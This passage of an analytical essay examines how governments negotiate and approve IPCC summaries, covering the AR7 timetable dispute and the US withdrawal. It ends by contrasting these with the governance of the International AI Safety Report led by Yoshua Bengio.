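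The dispute over past emissions resembled the one in Berlin. Emerging economies wanted to show what rich countries had emitted earlier, while the United States, Australia and New Zealand stressed how fast emissions had grown since 1990. In Interlaken, governments settled it by adding a number instead of deleting figures, as they had in Berlin. The IPCC authors confirmed that both percentages were accurate and said the only drawback was a longer text. It probably helped that governments had approved both numbers in Working Group III's summary a year earlier.

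The authors also turned down requests. India wanted the footnote to give the lifetime of each gas, and an author replied that scientists do not agree on a lifetime for carbon dioxide. When Ecuador questioned a "high confidence" rating, Hoesung Lee, the IPCC's chair, reminded delegates that the authors decide the ratings.

None of the four changes made a finding false or much weaker, and two made the text more precise. But three of them concern physical science, which governments now fight over less than who should cut emissions. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC* quotes the journalist Ajit Niranjan on a sharper exchange in the same session. Finland tried to have the summary name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia's objection kept the line out. The approved opening attributes warming to human activities, "principally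 through emissions of greenhouse gases", and mentions "unsustainable energy use". By Niranjan's account the proposal came from Finland, so governments refused an addition rather than cutting a sentence the scientists had drafted.

### Leaked drafts and official drafts

After the Interlaken session, some news outlets reported that governments had diluted the science. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* cited a leaked draft in which scientists discussed the effect of lobbying on climate policy. ZNetwork's *How Meat and Fossil Fuel Producers Watered Down the Latest IPCC Report* compared a scientists' draft that recommended phasing out all fossil fuels with the approved text, which uses the word "transitioning".

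Such comparisons can mislead, because the drafts that leaked in 2021 were several steps away from the 2023 summary. *Government Influence in Information Production of International Organizations* (Bayer and Crippa, 2024) describes three official versions of the Working Group III summary alone. IPCC authors finished a draft for governments in November 2021, revised it in response to written comments by 16 March 2022, and took it to the approval session five days later. Another team then chose material for the Synthesis Report. A sentence could have disappeared at any of these stages. Authors also had a reason of their own to drop recommendations, since the IPCC is not supposed to recommend policies.

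The evidence on phasing out fossil fuels is better than a leaked draft because it includes governments' written comments, which show who objected to which phrase. Hai (2025), in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, quotes these comments on the Working Group III draft. China wanted to replace "the phase-out of fossil fuels" with a "phase down of unabated coal power" and an end to inefficient subsidies. Saudi Arabia and India wanted to delete the phrase. The approved summary uses "phase-out" once, about facilities with high emissions. In December 2023 the United Arab Emirates, which was presiding over the UNFCCC's annual conference, claimed there was "no science" behind demands to phase out fossil fuels to limit warming to 1.5°C. Hai argues that it could say this partly because of the IPCC's wording.

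Bayer and Crippa also measured how much each paragraph changed from one official version to the next. They divided the smallest number of character changes needed to turn one version into the other by the length of the longer version, then subtracted the result from one. Identical texts score 1 and completely different ones score 0. The average paragraph scored 0.51 after the authors' revision and 0.39 after the session, so most of the rewriting took place before delegates met. Reordering a sentence lowers the score even if the meaning stays the same.

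Bayer and Crippa also compared the meaning in one case. The draft described how far gains in energy efficiency had fallen short of offsetting growing emissions from fossil fuels and industry. The IPCC authors toned this down considerably after the written comments, and it was softened further in the session. Looking only at the session would therefore miss the larger change.

### Eight summaries that grew

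*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) is the fullest comparison of drafts with approved texts. It compares the draft that governments received for comment with the final version for each of the eight summaries in the fourth and fifth assessments. All eight became longer, not counting figures and tables.

| Summary | Growth in words | Words deleted for every 100 added |
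|---|---|---|
| Working Group I, 2007 | 25% | 7 |
| Working Group II, 2007 | 17% | 47 |
| Working Group III, 2007 | 53% | 11 |
| Synthesis Report, 2007 | 31% | 17 |
| Working Group I, 2013 | 20% | 13 |
| Working Group II, 2014 | 25% | 12 |
| Working Group III, 2014 | 27% | 33 |
| Synthesis Report, 2014 | 35% | 9 |

On this measure Berlin was unusual, but less so than its reputation suggests. Its summary grew by about as much as the others, even though governments removed the figures on countries' emissions and the section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Working Group II's 2007 summary lost more text for every word it gained, without a comparable scandal. Deletions are therefore a small part of the changes to a summary, but governments can concentrate them on one topic, which an average over the whole document hides.

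Most of the politically sensitive passages that Mach and colleagues examined in the fifth assessment also grew. The text on the supposed pause in global warming, which the press had covered heavily before the session, went from 54 words to 128. The text on global economic damage went from 113 to 259. Governments agreed to delete one sensitive passage, a box in the 2014 Synthesis Report on the UNFCCC's objective of preventing dangerous climate change.

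Contested findings can survive approval, as the carbon budget did. This is the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before the world exceeds a given temperature. In September 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions in Working Group I's summary, and critics said that one figure put all the attention on carbon dioxide. *Changing climate change*, a study based partly on interviews with the summary's authors, describes how review comments and rumours had led them to prepare for resistance. The carbon budget was reportedly the last part of the summary that governments approved, and the dispute led to a longer explanation of cumulative emissions, which grew from 145 words to 275.

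A longer passage may be better because it contains an explanation that readers needed, or worse because its caveats bury the finding. At Interlaken, India and Norway warned that an extra sentence of temperature figures would dilute the message.

### Who made the changes, and why

To learn the purpose of each change, Mach's team traced all 886 revisions to Working Group II's 2014 summary. Authors made 598 of them, about two-thirds, before the session opened, in the draft they prepared after reading governments' written comments. The other 288 came from the session. The team gave each revision up to two purposes from a list of eleven.

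| Purpose | Share of purposes in authors' revisions | Share of purposes in session revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| Comprehensiveness of examples and concepts | 8% | 15% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |
| Emphasis | 9% | 12% |
| How heavily a statement is qualified | 5% | 6% |

These results support the defenders of approval in one respect. Delegates rarely changed how heavily statements were qualified during the session, but such changes should have been common if they spent most of their time adding doubt. They seem to have cared more about which examples the summary included and how useful it was for policy.

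The study has three weaknesses as evidence about political influence, however. IPCC authors made most of their early revisions in response to governments, so a change made before the session may still have come from a government. The list of purposes also has no category for political advantage. When a delegate asks for an example from his own region, the researchers might record a gain in comprehensiveness, whether he wanted a fuller picture or less attention on his country's emissions. Finally, the study counts each revision once, so a changed adjective weighs as much as a lost finding.

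The researchers were also close to their subject. Christopher Field, one of the four, co-chaired Working Group II while it wrote this summary, and Michael Mastrandrea, another, helped write the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty. They chose the summary because they knew it best, which probably helped them understand the reason for each change. But they were classifying work that they or their colleagues had done, and an outsider might have described some revisions less kindly. The word counts are less open to this bias.

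Governments' effect on readability was mixed. Flesch Reading Ease, a simple score that rises as sentences and words get shorter, went up for four of the eight summaries. Mach and colleagues conclude that on several measures IPCC summaries are as readable as professionally edited ones. On the Flesch score, though, only four of the eight matched summaries from the World Bank and the US National Climate Assessment. Scores of this kind don't measure vagueness, and a vague claim can be easy to read.

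### Which governments send the most comments

Much of the rewriting follows the written comments, so it matters who sends them. Bayer and Crippa (2025), in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, studied the comments on Working Group III's 2022 summary. The European Union and 42 governments sent 4,954 comments on a 43-page draft, or about 115 per page. Excluding the EU's comments and those that referred to no particular passage left 4,347 comments on 40 passages. Governments made an average of about four comments each on a passage, but the median was one.

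They asked whether countries with more oil wealth per person commented more, using a statistical model for counts:

log(expected comments) = passage effect + δ × oil wealth + control variables

The passage effect accounts for anything that makes one passage attract more comments than another, such as its length or topic. Three of the four versions of the model control for a country's emissions per dollar of economic output, and two of those also control for the size of its economy. The fullest version adds scientific output, the size of the delegation and whether English is an official language. The model uses the logarithm of oil wealth. In the simplest version δ is 0.27, so each one-unit increase in that logarithm multiplies the expected number of comments by about 1.3.

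The model predicts 3.3 comments per passage from Spain, which has almost no oil, 8.6 from Norway and 12.7 from Saudi Arabia. The Saudi estimate is very uncertain (5.5 to 29.3) because few countries have nearly as much oil. An increase of one standard deviation in oil wealth goes with about 1.24 more comments per passage, roughly a third of the average.

Bayer and Crippa's results concern oil producers more than carbon-intensive economies in general. Countries with higher emissions per dollar of output sent fewer comments once the model controlled for oil wealth, although this effect was no longer statistically significant in the fullest version. Their 2024 conference paper examined governments' fossil fuel income and reached similar conclusions about oil. For each additional percentage point of national output that came from oil income, a government was one to eight percentage points more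 likely to make a substantive comment on a given paragraph.

As a check, the conference paper repeated the analysis for purely editorial comments, which should have nothing to do with protecting an industry. Oil income had little or no effect on these. But coal and gas income was associated with more editorial comments in most versions of the analysis, so some governments with that income may comment more on everything.

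Comments also reflected other interests. Governments with large industrial sectors were about 40 percentage points more likely to comment on passages about carbon capture and storage (trapping carbon dioxide and burying it), and large agricultural producers were more likely, by a similar margin, to comment on land use. St Kitts and Nevis, Jamaica and St Lucia, small island states that climate change threatens directly, were among the most active commenters. A draft sentence on industry mentioned carbon capture "for remaining CO2". Norway asked to delete those words, which would have removed a limit on its role, while St Lucia wanted a footnote about the technology's drawbacks.

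Bayer and Crippa do not claim a strictly causal effect and stress that governments may have good reasons to comment. A delegation that knows its own industry may spot a mistake. Their regressions include only governments that sent comments, and they count attempts to change the text without recording which succeeded. The study therefore shows which governments try to influence the summary, but not whether their attempts bias it.

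Whether a comment succeeds depends on the report's authors. In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue that ties between authors and governments of the same nationality can bias a report. This influence would be separate from the pressure that delegates apply in the session.

### Who speaks in the session, and against whom

A government can send comments from home, but it needs delegates at the session to defend them. The sixth assessment's Working Group sessions took place online because of the pandemic, which made attending cheaper. *Government participation in virtual negotiations* (Bayer, Crippa and colleagues, 2024) compared the size of delegations at these sessions with those at the equivalent sessions of the fifth assessment. Delegations might have grown anyway as climate change became more prominent, so the paper subtracted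 the growth in delegations to the Synthesis Report sessions, which took place in person both times. The online format added about two delegates per country.

Larger delegations also spoke more often, but the link was weaker for countries in distant time zones. There was no link for those furthest from Europe, in the Pacific, East Asia and Latin America, whose delegates often had to take part late at night or early in the morning. The Interlaken session overran, and many small delegations left before it ended. One delegate, close to tears, said "it is our lives that we are here fighting for!"

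Bayer and colleagues counted how often the Earth Negotiations Bulletin mentioned each country. The Bulletin's writers concentrate on notable interventions rather than transcribing the sessions, so a country with few mentions may have spoken more than the count suggests. How often a country speaks also doesn't show whether it gets the changes it wants.

Hai used the same kind of record to examine which countries oppose each other. For 574 statements in the six Working Group summaries of the fifth and sixth assessments, he noted which countries objected to the draft wording and which defended it. He then used a model to place every country on a single line. Countries that repeatedly objected to the same sentences are close together, and countries that repeatedly defended them are at the other end.

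The United States and other countries that industrialised early were at one end of the line, and emerging economies such as India were at the other. Countries' voting positions in the UN General Assembly accounted for 48% of the variation, and their total emissions for only 13%. Small vulnerable states were in the middle, partly because the model treats silence as a moderate position, so a country whose only delegate is too exhausted to speak looks neutral.

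Hai left out Synthesis Reports because they repeat earlier statements, but the dispute at Interlaken over past emissions fits his pattern closely, with India, China, Brazil and others on one side and the United States and its allies on the other. The argument about methane fits less well, since Togo, Niger and South Africa preferred New Zealand's wording.

Hai also tested whether large polluters argue with each other less when the evidence is weak, since they could then agree to stress the doubts. He found a small effect in that direction. Saudi Arabia and the United States agreed on 14 of the 574 statements and disagreed on 22. He estimates that moving from the most certain statements to the most uncertain would remove about two of those disagreements, though the estimate is imprecise. If the effect is real, better evidence does not make approval easier, because large emitters are less able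 to stress uncertainty together and have more reason to argue about who should act.

### Whether the findings lean towards caution

People who think governments weaken the science expect approved findings to be too cautious, while people who distrust the authors expect them to be too alarming. None of these studies tested either expectation directly. A direct test would have to classify each change as weakening or strengthening a finding, then check whether the draft or the approved version matched the chapter better. Mach's team recorded when a revision changed how heavily a statement was qualified, but that category includes both adding and removing caveats.

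In *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, a lead author of an IPCC health chapter says that authors may avoid clear statements because they keep getting critical comments. If so, much of the caution enters the text before an approval session begins. *Knowledge Politics in the Context of International Climate Negotiations*, from the German research institute SWP, points out that the IPCC has to give many of its results as ranges, which leave room for interpretation and so invite political interventions. For example, a government could ask the authors to put the reassuring end of a range first without changing any numbers.

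Known mistakes do not settle the matter. The worst errors in the 2007 report exaggerated harm, and the Dutch auditors found that its summaries concentrated on bad news. In the other direction, the IPCC reported evidence of human influence in 1995, sooner than it had expected in 1990. These cases are also a skewed sample, because a journalist can make a story out of a false claim that glaciers will vanish by 2035, but few people look for a sentence that was slightly too mild.

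Comparing old projections with what later happened would show whether the IPCC had been too cautious overall, but not whether governments had caused that caution. The official drafts and governments' comments are public, so researchers could trace a weakened sentence back to the objection that preceded it. But authors write their first drafts knowing who will comment on them, and researchers could not trace claims that authors decided to leave out from the start.

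## Does approval bind governments? The 1.5°C report, UNEP's 2025 outlook and the IPCC's seventh cycle

Approval is meant to make governments stand by a summary afterwards. According to *Klimawandel* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa, approved findings count as a factual basis that every government recognises. No IPCC rule specifies what this recognition commits a government to. Recognition creates no legal duty, and a government can approve a finding and then do nothing about it. Defenders of the procedure claim a narrower benefit, that governments will not dispute in negotiations what they have already agreed.

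### Approved findings in treaties and courts

Decisions at the annual UNFCCC conferences are good evidence for this claim. In Glasgow in 2021, governments recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires cutting global carbon dioxide emissions by 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reaching net zero around mid-century. Those numbers came from a summary that governments had approved in 2018. In Dubai in 2023, governments concluded the first global stocktake, the five-yearly review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement of 2015. Their decision repeated AR6's figures for the cuts needed in greenhouse gas emissions, which were 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, relative to 2019.

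IPCC authors also took part in the stocktake's workshops. Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, said in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* that these authors challenged countries' arguments and could show that national pledges fell far short of the 1.5°C goal. In Dubai governments agreed for the first time to begin "transitioning away from fossil fuels", and Civillini (2024), in *IPCC's input into key UN climate review at risk*, credits AR6 with a prominent role in that outcome.

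These numbers are global totals, like the findings that governments had approved fairly easily in Berlin. The conference decisions therefore show that approved numbers can enter a treaty process when they impose no obligation on any particular government.

Judges have relied on the IPCC too. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an association of older Swiss women that had sued over their government's climate policy. The court gave weight to the IPCC's reports partly because of how the IPCC reviews, approves and corrects them. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on states' climate obligations, the International Court of Justice noted that participants generally agreed that IPCC reports were the best available science. Those participants included Saudi Arabia and the United States, which had reasons to contest the evidence.

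An earlier case makes it harder to credit line-by-line approval for this. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order, won by the campaign group Urgenda, that the Netherlands cut its emissions by at least 25% from the 1990 level by the end of 2020. The figure came from a range of 25–40% for developed countries in Working Group III's 2007 report. That range was in a box in one of the chapters, not in the approved summary, so no plenary had approved it line by line. Governments cited the chapter in a footnote to a UNFCCC decision later that year, and the court relied on the range partly because governments had gone on to use it themselves.

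### Approved in Incheon, "noted" in Katowice

The 2018 summary had a much rougher reception than the Glasgow decision suggests. The Paris conference had invited the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and how to stay within that limit. Governments approved the summary in Incheon, South Korea, in October 2018, and the United States joined the consensus. The State Department then said that the panel's acceptance of the report "does not imply endorsement by the United States of the specific findings". That is a fair description of the chapters but not of the summary, which the American delegates had just approved.

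Two months later, governments met in Katowice, Poland, for the annual UNFCCC conference. In its scientific advisory body, small island states and many others wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia would only agree to "note" it. The State Department said that welcoming the report would mean endorsing it. The body works by consensus, so it finished without agreeing any text on the report. A week later, the conference's final decision welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use the information in it, but gave no opinion of its contents.

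In Katowice, the four delegations argued about the verb but did not offer rival numbers. At the next round of talks, in Bonn in June 2019, Saudi Arabia cast doubt on the report by emphasising gaps in its science, even though it had joined the consensus approving the report eight months earlier.

Yet Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia joined the 2021 Glasgow decision that quoted the 45% figure. So did the United States, which by then had a new president. The summary had not changed since Incheon. Approval seems to have kept the figure available to negotiators, but governments used it when it suited their interests.

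### UNEP's outlook appears without a summary

UNEP also publishes the Global Environment Outlook, which covers biodiversity, land and pollution as well as climate. Governments agreed on a summary for the 2019 edition. Delegates met in Nairobi in late October 2025 to negotiate a summary of the next edition, written by 287 scientists from 82 countries, but failed to agree on one.

The Guardian named Saudi Arabia, Iran, Russia, Turkey and Argentina among the countries that objected to references to fossil fuels, plastics and eating less meat. Robert Watson, a former IPCC chair who co-chaired the assessment, told the BBC that a small number of countries had "hijacked" the process. By his account, the United States joined only at the very end, by teleconference, and said it could not agree with most of the report, including the findings on climate change, biodiversity and subsidies. Watson was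 defending his colleagues' work, but Britain, speaking for 28 countries, also accused others of trying to depart from the science.

The scientists refused to soften their findings, and UNEP published the full report in December without an approved summary. In Berlin, IPCC authors had accepted deep cuts to their summary, and every government had agreed to what remained. A negotiator can no more hold other delegations to the UNEP report than to an academic book.

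By refusing the whole text, the objecting governments also gave up influence over what ministers would read. A negotiated summary would probably have contained some of their wording, and ministers would have read that instead of the scientists' version. Readers were left with a report that those governments had not influenced at this stage. The governments may not have minded if they expected few ministers to open a report of more than a thousand pages.

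### The dispute over dates

In the IPCC's seventh cycle (AR7), governments have spent almost three years arguing about when the three Working Groups should finish their reports. The cycle began in July 2023. At Istanbul in January 2024, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 January 2024* (2024), governments worked through the last night before agreeing which reports to produce. They also set 2029 for the Synthesis Report, but chose no dates for the reports it will combine.

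In the six earlier cycles, governments settled the timetable between 7 and 23 months after the start. Øvrebø (2026) reports in *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp*, written for a Norwegian climate publication, that they routinely followed the scientists' advice on dates.

This time the dates affect a treaty negotiation. The second global stocktake ends in November 2028 at COP33. Stocktakes come more often than IPCC assessments, so their schedules don't stay aligned. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, writes that the Panel saw the problem in 2017. It considered a five-year cycle, a ten-year cycle with an update halfway, and extra special reports for the stocktake, but a task group could not choose among them.

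The European Union, small island states, most of the least developed countries and many in Latin America want all three reports in 2028. The scientists who lead the Working Groups recommend the same. The Netherlands argued that later delivery would "significantly lower the policy relevance" of the assessment. Adão Soares Barbosa, who represented Timor-Leste in 2024, asked what the reports were good for if they could not inform the stocktake.

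India, Saudi Arabia and Russia have argued most persistently for finishing the reports on impacts and mitigation in 2029. China and Kenya have also asked for more time. The case for waiting is partly about fairness, because researchers in poorer countries take longer to publish in journals and an early deadline would exclude more of their work. It would also make reviews of different reports overlap, which is hardest for governments with few staff. Joyce Kimutai, who represented Kenya in 2024, feared a report that was "not comprehensive, not robust". India and Saudi Arabia add that the IPCC serves purposes beyond the stocktake and should not let an outside process set its pace.

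The Working Group co-chairs replied that they had overlapped the reviews so that experts could read two drafts together. Saint Kitts and Nevis pointed out that this cycle has fewer special reports than the last. Under the co-chairs' revised plan, Working Group III would finish five years and two months after the start of AR7, compared with six years for AR5 and five years and one month for AR4. That is short by recent standards but not unprecedented. But the authors were chosen only in August 2025, which leaves them about three years to write and revise.

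Some of the countries asking for more time benefit from a later report. Dpa reported that Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and China, which all produce a lot of oil, gas or coal, had tried to delay the reports. Kenya is not a large fossil fuel producer, so its concerns about capacity are easier to take at face value. De Pryck told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but that some of the comments on inclusivity were legitimate.

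The fairness argument is also weak because many of the countries it is meant to protect reject it. In Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026), the group of least developed countries calls the delay "a betrayal" of vulnerable nations. The group is not entirely united, however. Three members, Burundi, Guinea and Tanzania, sided with India and Saudi Arabia in a procedural argument in Bangkok about how to prepare the next round of talks.

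### Bangkok, Addis Ababa and the December budget

Before governments met in Bangkok in March 2026, they had failed to agree on a timetable at meetings in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou and Lima. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, left the timetable off the provisional agenda because he saw no sign of flexibility. Saudi Arabia, supported by India, China, Kenya and others, insisted on adding it and warned that the Panel might otherwise fail to approve its budget. The Panel added it on the first day. By then some small delegations had decided not to come, and some of those present had no instructions on the timetable.

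Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026) reports that Singapore then suggested governments send in written views, which the secretariat would turn into an options paper. The Cook Islands and about a dozen others opposed more submissions because time was short. Skea drafted a decision asking the secretariat for such a paper, but India, Russia and Saudi Arabia preferred a task group of governments. One of the vice-chairs then offered a compromise that included a task group, but eleven countries, mostly European, could not support it. When Skea removed the task group, about seventeen developing and emerging economies objected. The session ended with no decision, even on how to prepare for the next discussion.

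Both sides therefore used consensus to block proposals in Bangkok. The countries that wanted an early date rejected the task group, perhaps because they expected its work to use up the remaining months. But without a decision there was no date, which hurt those countries more than the others.

The mistrust spread to routine business. Governments could not approve the official reports of their three previous sessions, because many European countries wanted the reports to name the speakers and Saudi Arabia did not. Governments also discussed reviewing the IPCC's procedures. Saudi Arabia, India and Russia wanted the rules to say that external factors should not affect the timing of reports. The Panel adopted a text so vague that some countries thought the review was over and others thought it had just begun.

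Skea had said the Panel needed to decide by the end of 2026 for the reports to be ready for the stocktake. In October, governments met in Addis Ababa, where a contact group started only on the second day. It produced seven options and reduced them to four.

| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III | Reports ready before COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
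| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | I and II |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | I only |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

The co-chairs had proposed option 1 in Lima, and option 3 came from Saudi and Indian submissions. The technical part of the stocktake, in which experts assess the evidence, ends in June 2028. Only Working Group I would finish by then under any of the four options. Antigua and Barbuda's proposal to finish everything by April 2028 did not reach the final list. The argument is now about whether the other two reports will arrive in time for the last, political phase. Matti Goldberg, a former UNFCCC official, told Carbon Brief that this was "already kind of late" for serious consideration. He thought publication in 2028 would still put much more pressure on governments but would not change their basic interests.

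When Skea suspended the session on the Friday evening, many delegations from least developed countries and small island states had already left, Varadhan (2026) reported in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal*. The 2025 talks in Hangzhou also overran, by more than 30 hours, and the remaining governments took the final decisions without many of the smallest delegations. Overruns suit governments that are content with no decision, and the small states that most want the reports early are the least able to stay and argue for them.

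The Panel also left Addis Ababa without a budget. The IPCC depends on voluntary contributions, and in Bangkok the head of UNEP had warned that spending had exceeded them for several years. Delegates had discussed paying for two representatives from each developing country instead of one. UA.News' *IPCC scientists continue AR7 work despite deadlock* reports the secretariat's estimate that this could raise the cost of finishing the cycle by up to a quarter. The proposal would have addressed part of the complaint about inclusion, but it failed along with the timetable and the budget. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes the result as a "serious funding crisis".

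The dispute then spread to the UNFCCC's November conference in Antalya, Turkey, where Russia, India and Saudi Arabia opposed having the reports ready for the stocktake, according to Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

Governments resumed the IPCC session online in early December, agreed a budget for 2027 and put off the timetable until they meet in Singapore in March 2027. Skea said he was encouraged. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs Working Group I, told the newspaper Le Figaro that the IPCC's press release was "optimistic", even "misleading", because work could continue only under very difficult conditions. Carbon Brief's reporter had heard that the decision covers work only until the Singapore session and defers other milestones (*IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

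### The American exit

American delegates joined the consensus on every IPCC summary up to 2023. The February 2025 session in Hangzhou was the first IPCC session the United States missed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). In January 2026 President Trump ordered his government to withdraw from the IPCC, the UNFCCC and dozens of other international bodies.

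An administration that rejected the findings left the IPCC despite thirty-five years of agreed summaries, which is the clearest evidence against the idea that approval gives lasting ownership. The officials who approve a text can speak only for the government of the day. Their approval may still matter to a later government, since IPCC membership is open to every member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, and a future president could send delegates back without having to rejoin a treaty.

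Governments had already failed to agree on a timetable in Istanbul and Sofia in 2024, when the United States was still taking part, so American withdrawal does not explain why the timetable is missing. But Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia told Carbon Brief that the countries opposing the faster schedule were gaining influence because climate diplomacy lacked leadership.

### Editing, blocking and delaying

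Consensus gives a government three different powers over an assessment, and the IPCC limits some of them better than others.

Governments are most constrained when they edit the summary, because authors can refuse unsupported wording. Even when a government gets the wording it wants, outsiders can compare the approved text with the draft.

Blocking does more damage to a summary, but a blocked finding stays in the underlying report, where scientists can publicise it, as they did after Berlin and Nairobi. The threat of a footnote also restrains a government that objects alone.

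Delay takes the least effort, because a government can hold up a report without saying which findings it dislikes, or whether it dislikes any. It can give reasons that are partly true, such as the workload of reviewers in poor countries. Authors can correct a delegate who misstates the evidence, but they have no similar authority over dates. If two countries disagree with a sentence, a footnote can record their disagreement, but footnotes can't settle a dispute over when to publish.

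If governments cannot reach consensus on a procedural question, the IPCC's principles place it under the regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, which allow votes. No published account of these sessions describes a government forcing a vote on the timetable. Governments that lost a vote could say that the others had imposed the schedule on them, and the Panel would then need the same governments to approve the summaries by consensus.

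Authors can reduce the harm somewhat. After Addis Ababa, nearly 120 of the 664 AR7 authors signed an open letter promising to keep working, and drafting has continued without agreed dates. If the reports miss the stocktake, governments can cite other sources, including UNEP's annual reports on the gap between pledges and climate goals. Hare worried that the IPCC's absence would make room for "so-called science".

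The length of the dispute over the schedule suggests that governments expect approved summaries to constrain them. Most of the studies the IPCC will assess are already public or soon will be, so a later date mainly delays the point at which every government endorses a common summary of them. If approval had no effect, oil exporters would have little reason to resist a schedule for six sessions. However, some of the resistance comes from other countries, such as Kenya, and a well-publicised report might worry exporters even without government approval.

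At the Singapore session, governments will also consider the cycle's first special report, on climate change and cities, so delegates who still disagree about the timetable will have its summary to negotiate too.

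## The International AI Safety Report: a summary written without government approval

In January 2024, governments began arguing about when the IPCC should publish its next reports. Over the following two years, a team of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio published an interim assessment of AI, two full reports and two shorter updates, none of which needed government approval.

The British government commissioned Bengio to lead an international report on AI safety at the AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award in computing. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), 30 nations agreed at the summit to develop an "international, independent, and inclusive" report on the risks and capabilities of the most advanced AI. The Carnegie Endowment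 (2024), an American think tank, wrote that the precedent of climate change suggests a shared, science-based picture of reality is an important first step towards collective action.

The UK government announced the rules for the report in February 2024 and said they were inspired by best practice at the IPCC and similar bodies. A commentator quoted in *Publication of the International Scientific Report*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the interim version "the closest thing we've got to an IPCC report for AI". Like IPCC reports, the AI report relies on experts whom governments nominate, summarises other people's research and avoids recommending policies. But it has no approval session, and governments cannot change or delete its text.

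### Who decides on the wording

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for producing the report. The chair chooses the writers and a group of senior advisers, sets the scope, and has final authority over the content, "including wording in the final version". At the IPCC, by contrast, governments approve the outline before the authors start and the summary's wording after they finish.

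Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each country invited to Bletchley nominates a member, as do the EU, the UN and, since the first full report, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. The chair and secretariat must seek consensus among its members, but the chair decides if there is none. Members who still disagree with the near-final text can have their views printed in a footnote or appendix.

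At the IPCC, the threat of a dissenting footnote pushes delegates to compromise. In the International AI Safety Report, a footnote is added only after the chair has settled the text, so a dissenter can publicise an objection but cannot use it to bargain for softer wording. The members are also a more mixed group than IPCC delegates. For the interim report, the United States nominated a Department of Commerce official, Brazil a professor and Japan a Sony executive.

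The secretariat recruits the writers, convenes the panel, compiles its comments and coordinates the resulting edits. Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, hosts the secretariat, which had nine staff there and five at Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio founded, for the 2026 edition. The British government commissioned the report, and Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) credits the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with supporting it.

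For the second edition, outside specialists reviewed early drafts on their subjects. A consolidated draft then went to the panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society groups. The writers and the chair used the comments they thought appropriate. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that "the independent writing team jointly had full discretion over its content", under the chair's leadership. The rules instead give the chair alone the final say, though the difference would matter only if Bengio and his writers disagreed. The disclaimer adds that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any government that supported it.

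The UK government wrote the rules for the first two publications and planned to update them before any later ones. The rules are on its web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024). By July 2025, when planning for the second edition was ending, the page's log showed only one change, a new list of panel members.

### Five publications in under two years

| Publication | Date | Interval | What changed |
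|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Six months after Bletchley | No company reviewers |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | Eight months | Companies and more civil society groups reviewed the draft; the OECD joined the panel |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | Eight and a half months | Short report on capabilities and what they imply for risks |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Six weeks | Short report on technical safeguards and risk management |
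| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | Ten weeks | Narrower scope; specific scenarios and forecasts; no American panel member |

Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Bengio (2024) admitted in it that the schedule had forced difficult decisions about procedure and scope. He restricted input to the writers, the senior advisers, a few specialists and a very small number of civil society organisations, and kept companies out to avoid conflicts of interest. The exclusion was incomplete, since Japan's panel member worked for Sony and one senior adviser moved to Meta after contributing. For the next edition, Bengio invited evidence from companies, because they had driven most of the recent advances and did much of the research on assessing risks.

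The interim report presented some of the disagreement in its main text. Some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. On bias, the report explained why some researchers think fairness must reduce accuracy, then gave evidence that developers can often avoid this trade-off. The contributors also stated that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major".

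A page headed "Differing views" had only two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland. He thought the tone was excessively negative and could weaken the report's influence on policymakers by making the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did. He also called the neglect of human rights assessments a significant omission.

The other 31 panel members recorded no dissent, although they included nominees of China, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, countries whose delegates argue for days over IPCC summaries. They may have agreed with the text, but they also had less reason to fight over it, because the report did not commit their governments to anything, identify which countries should act, or feed into treaty negotiations.

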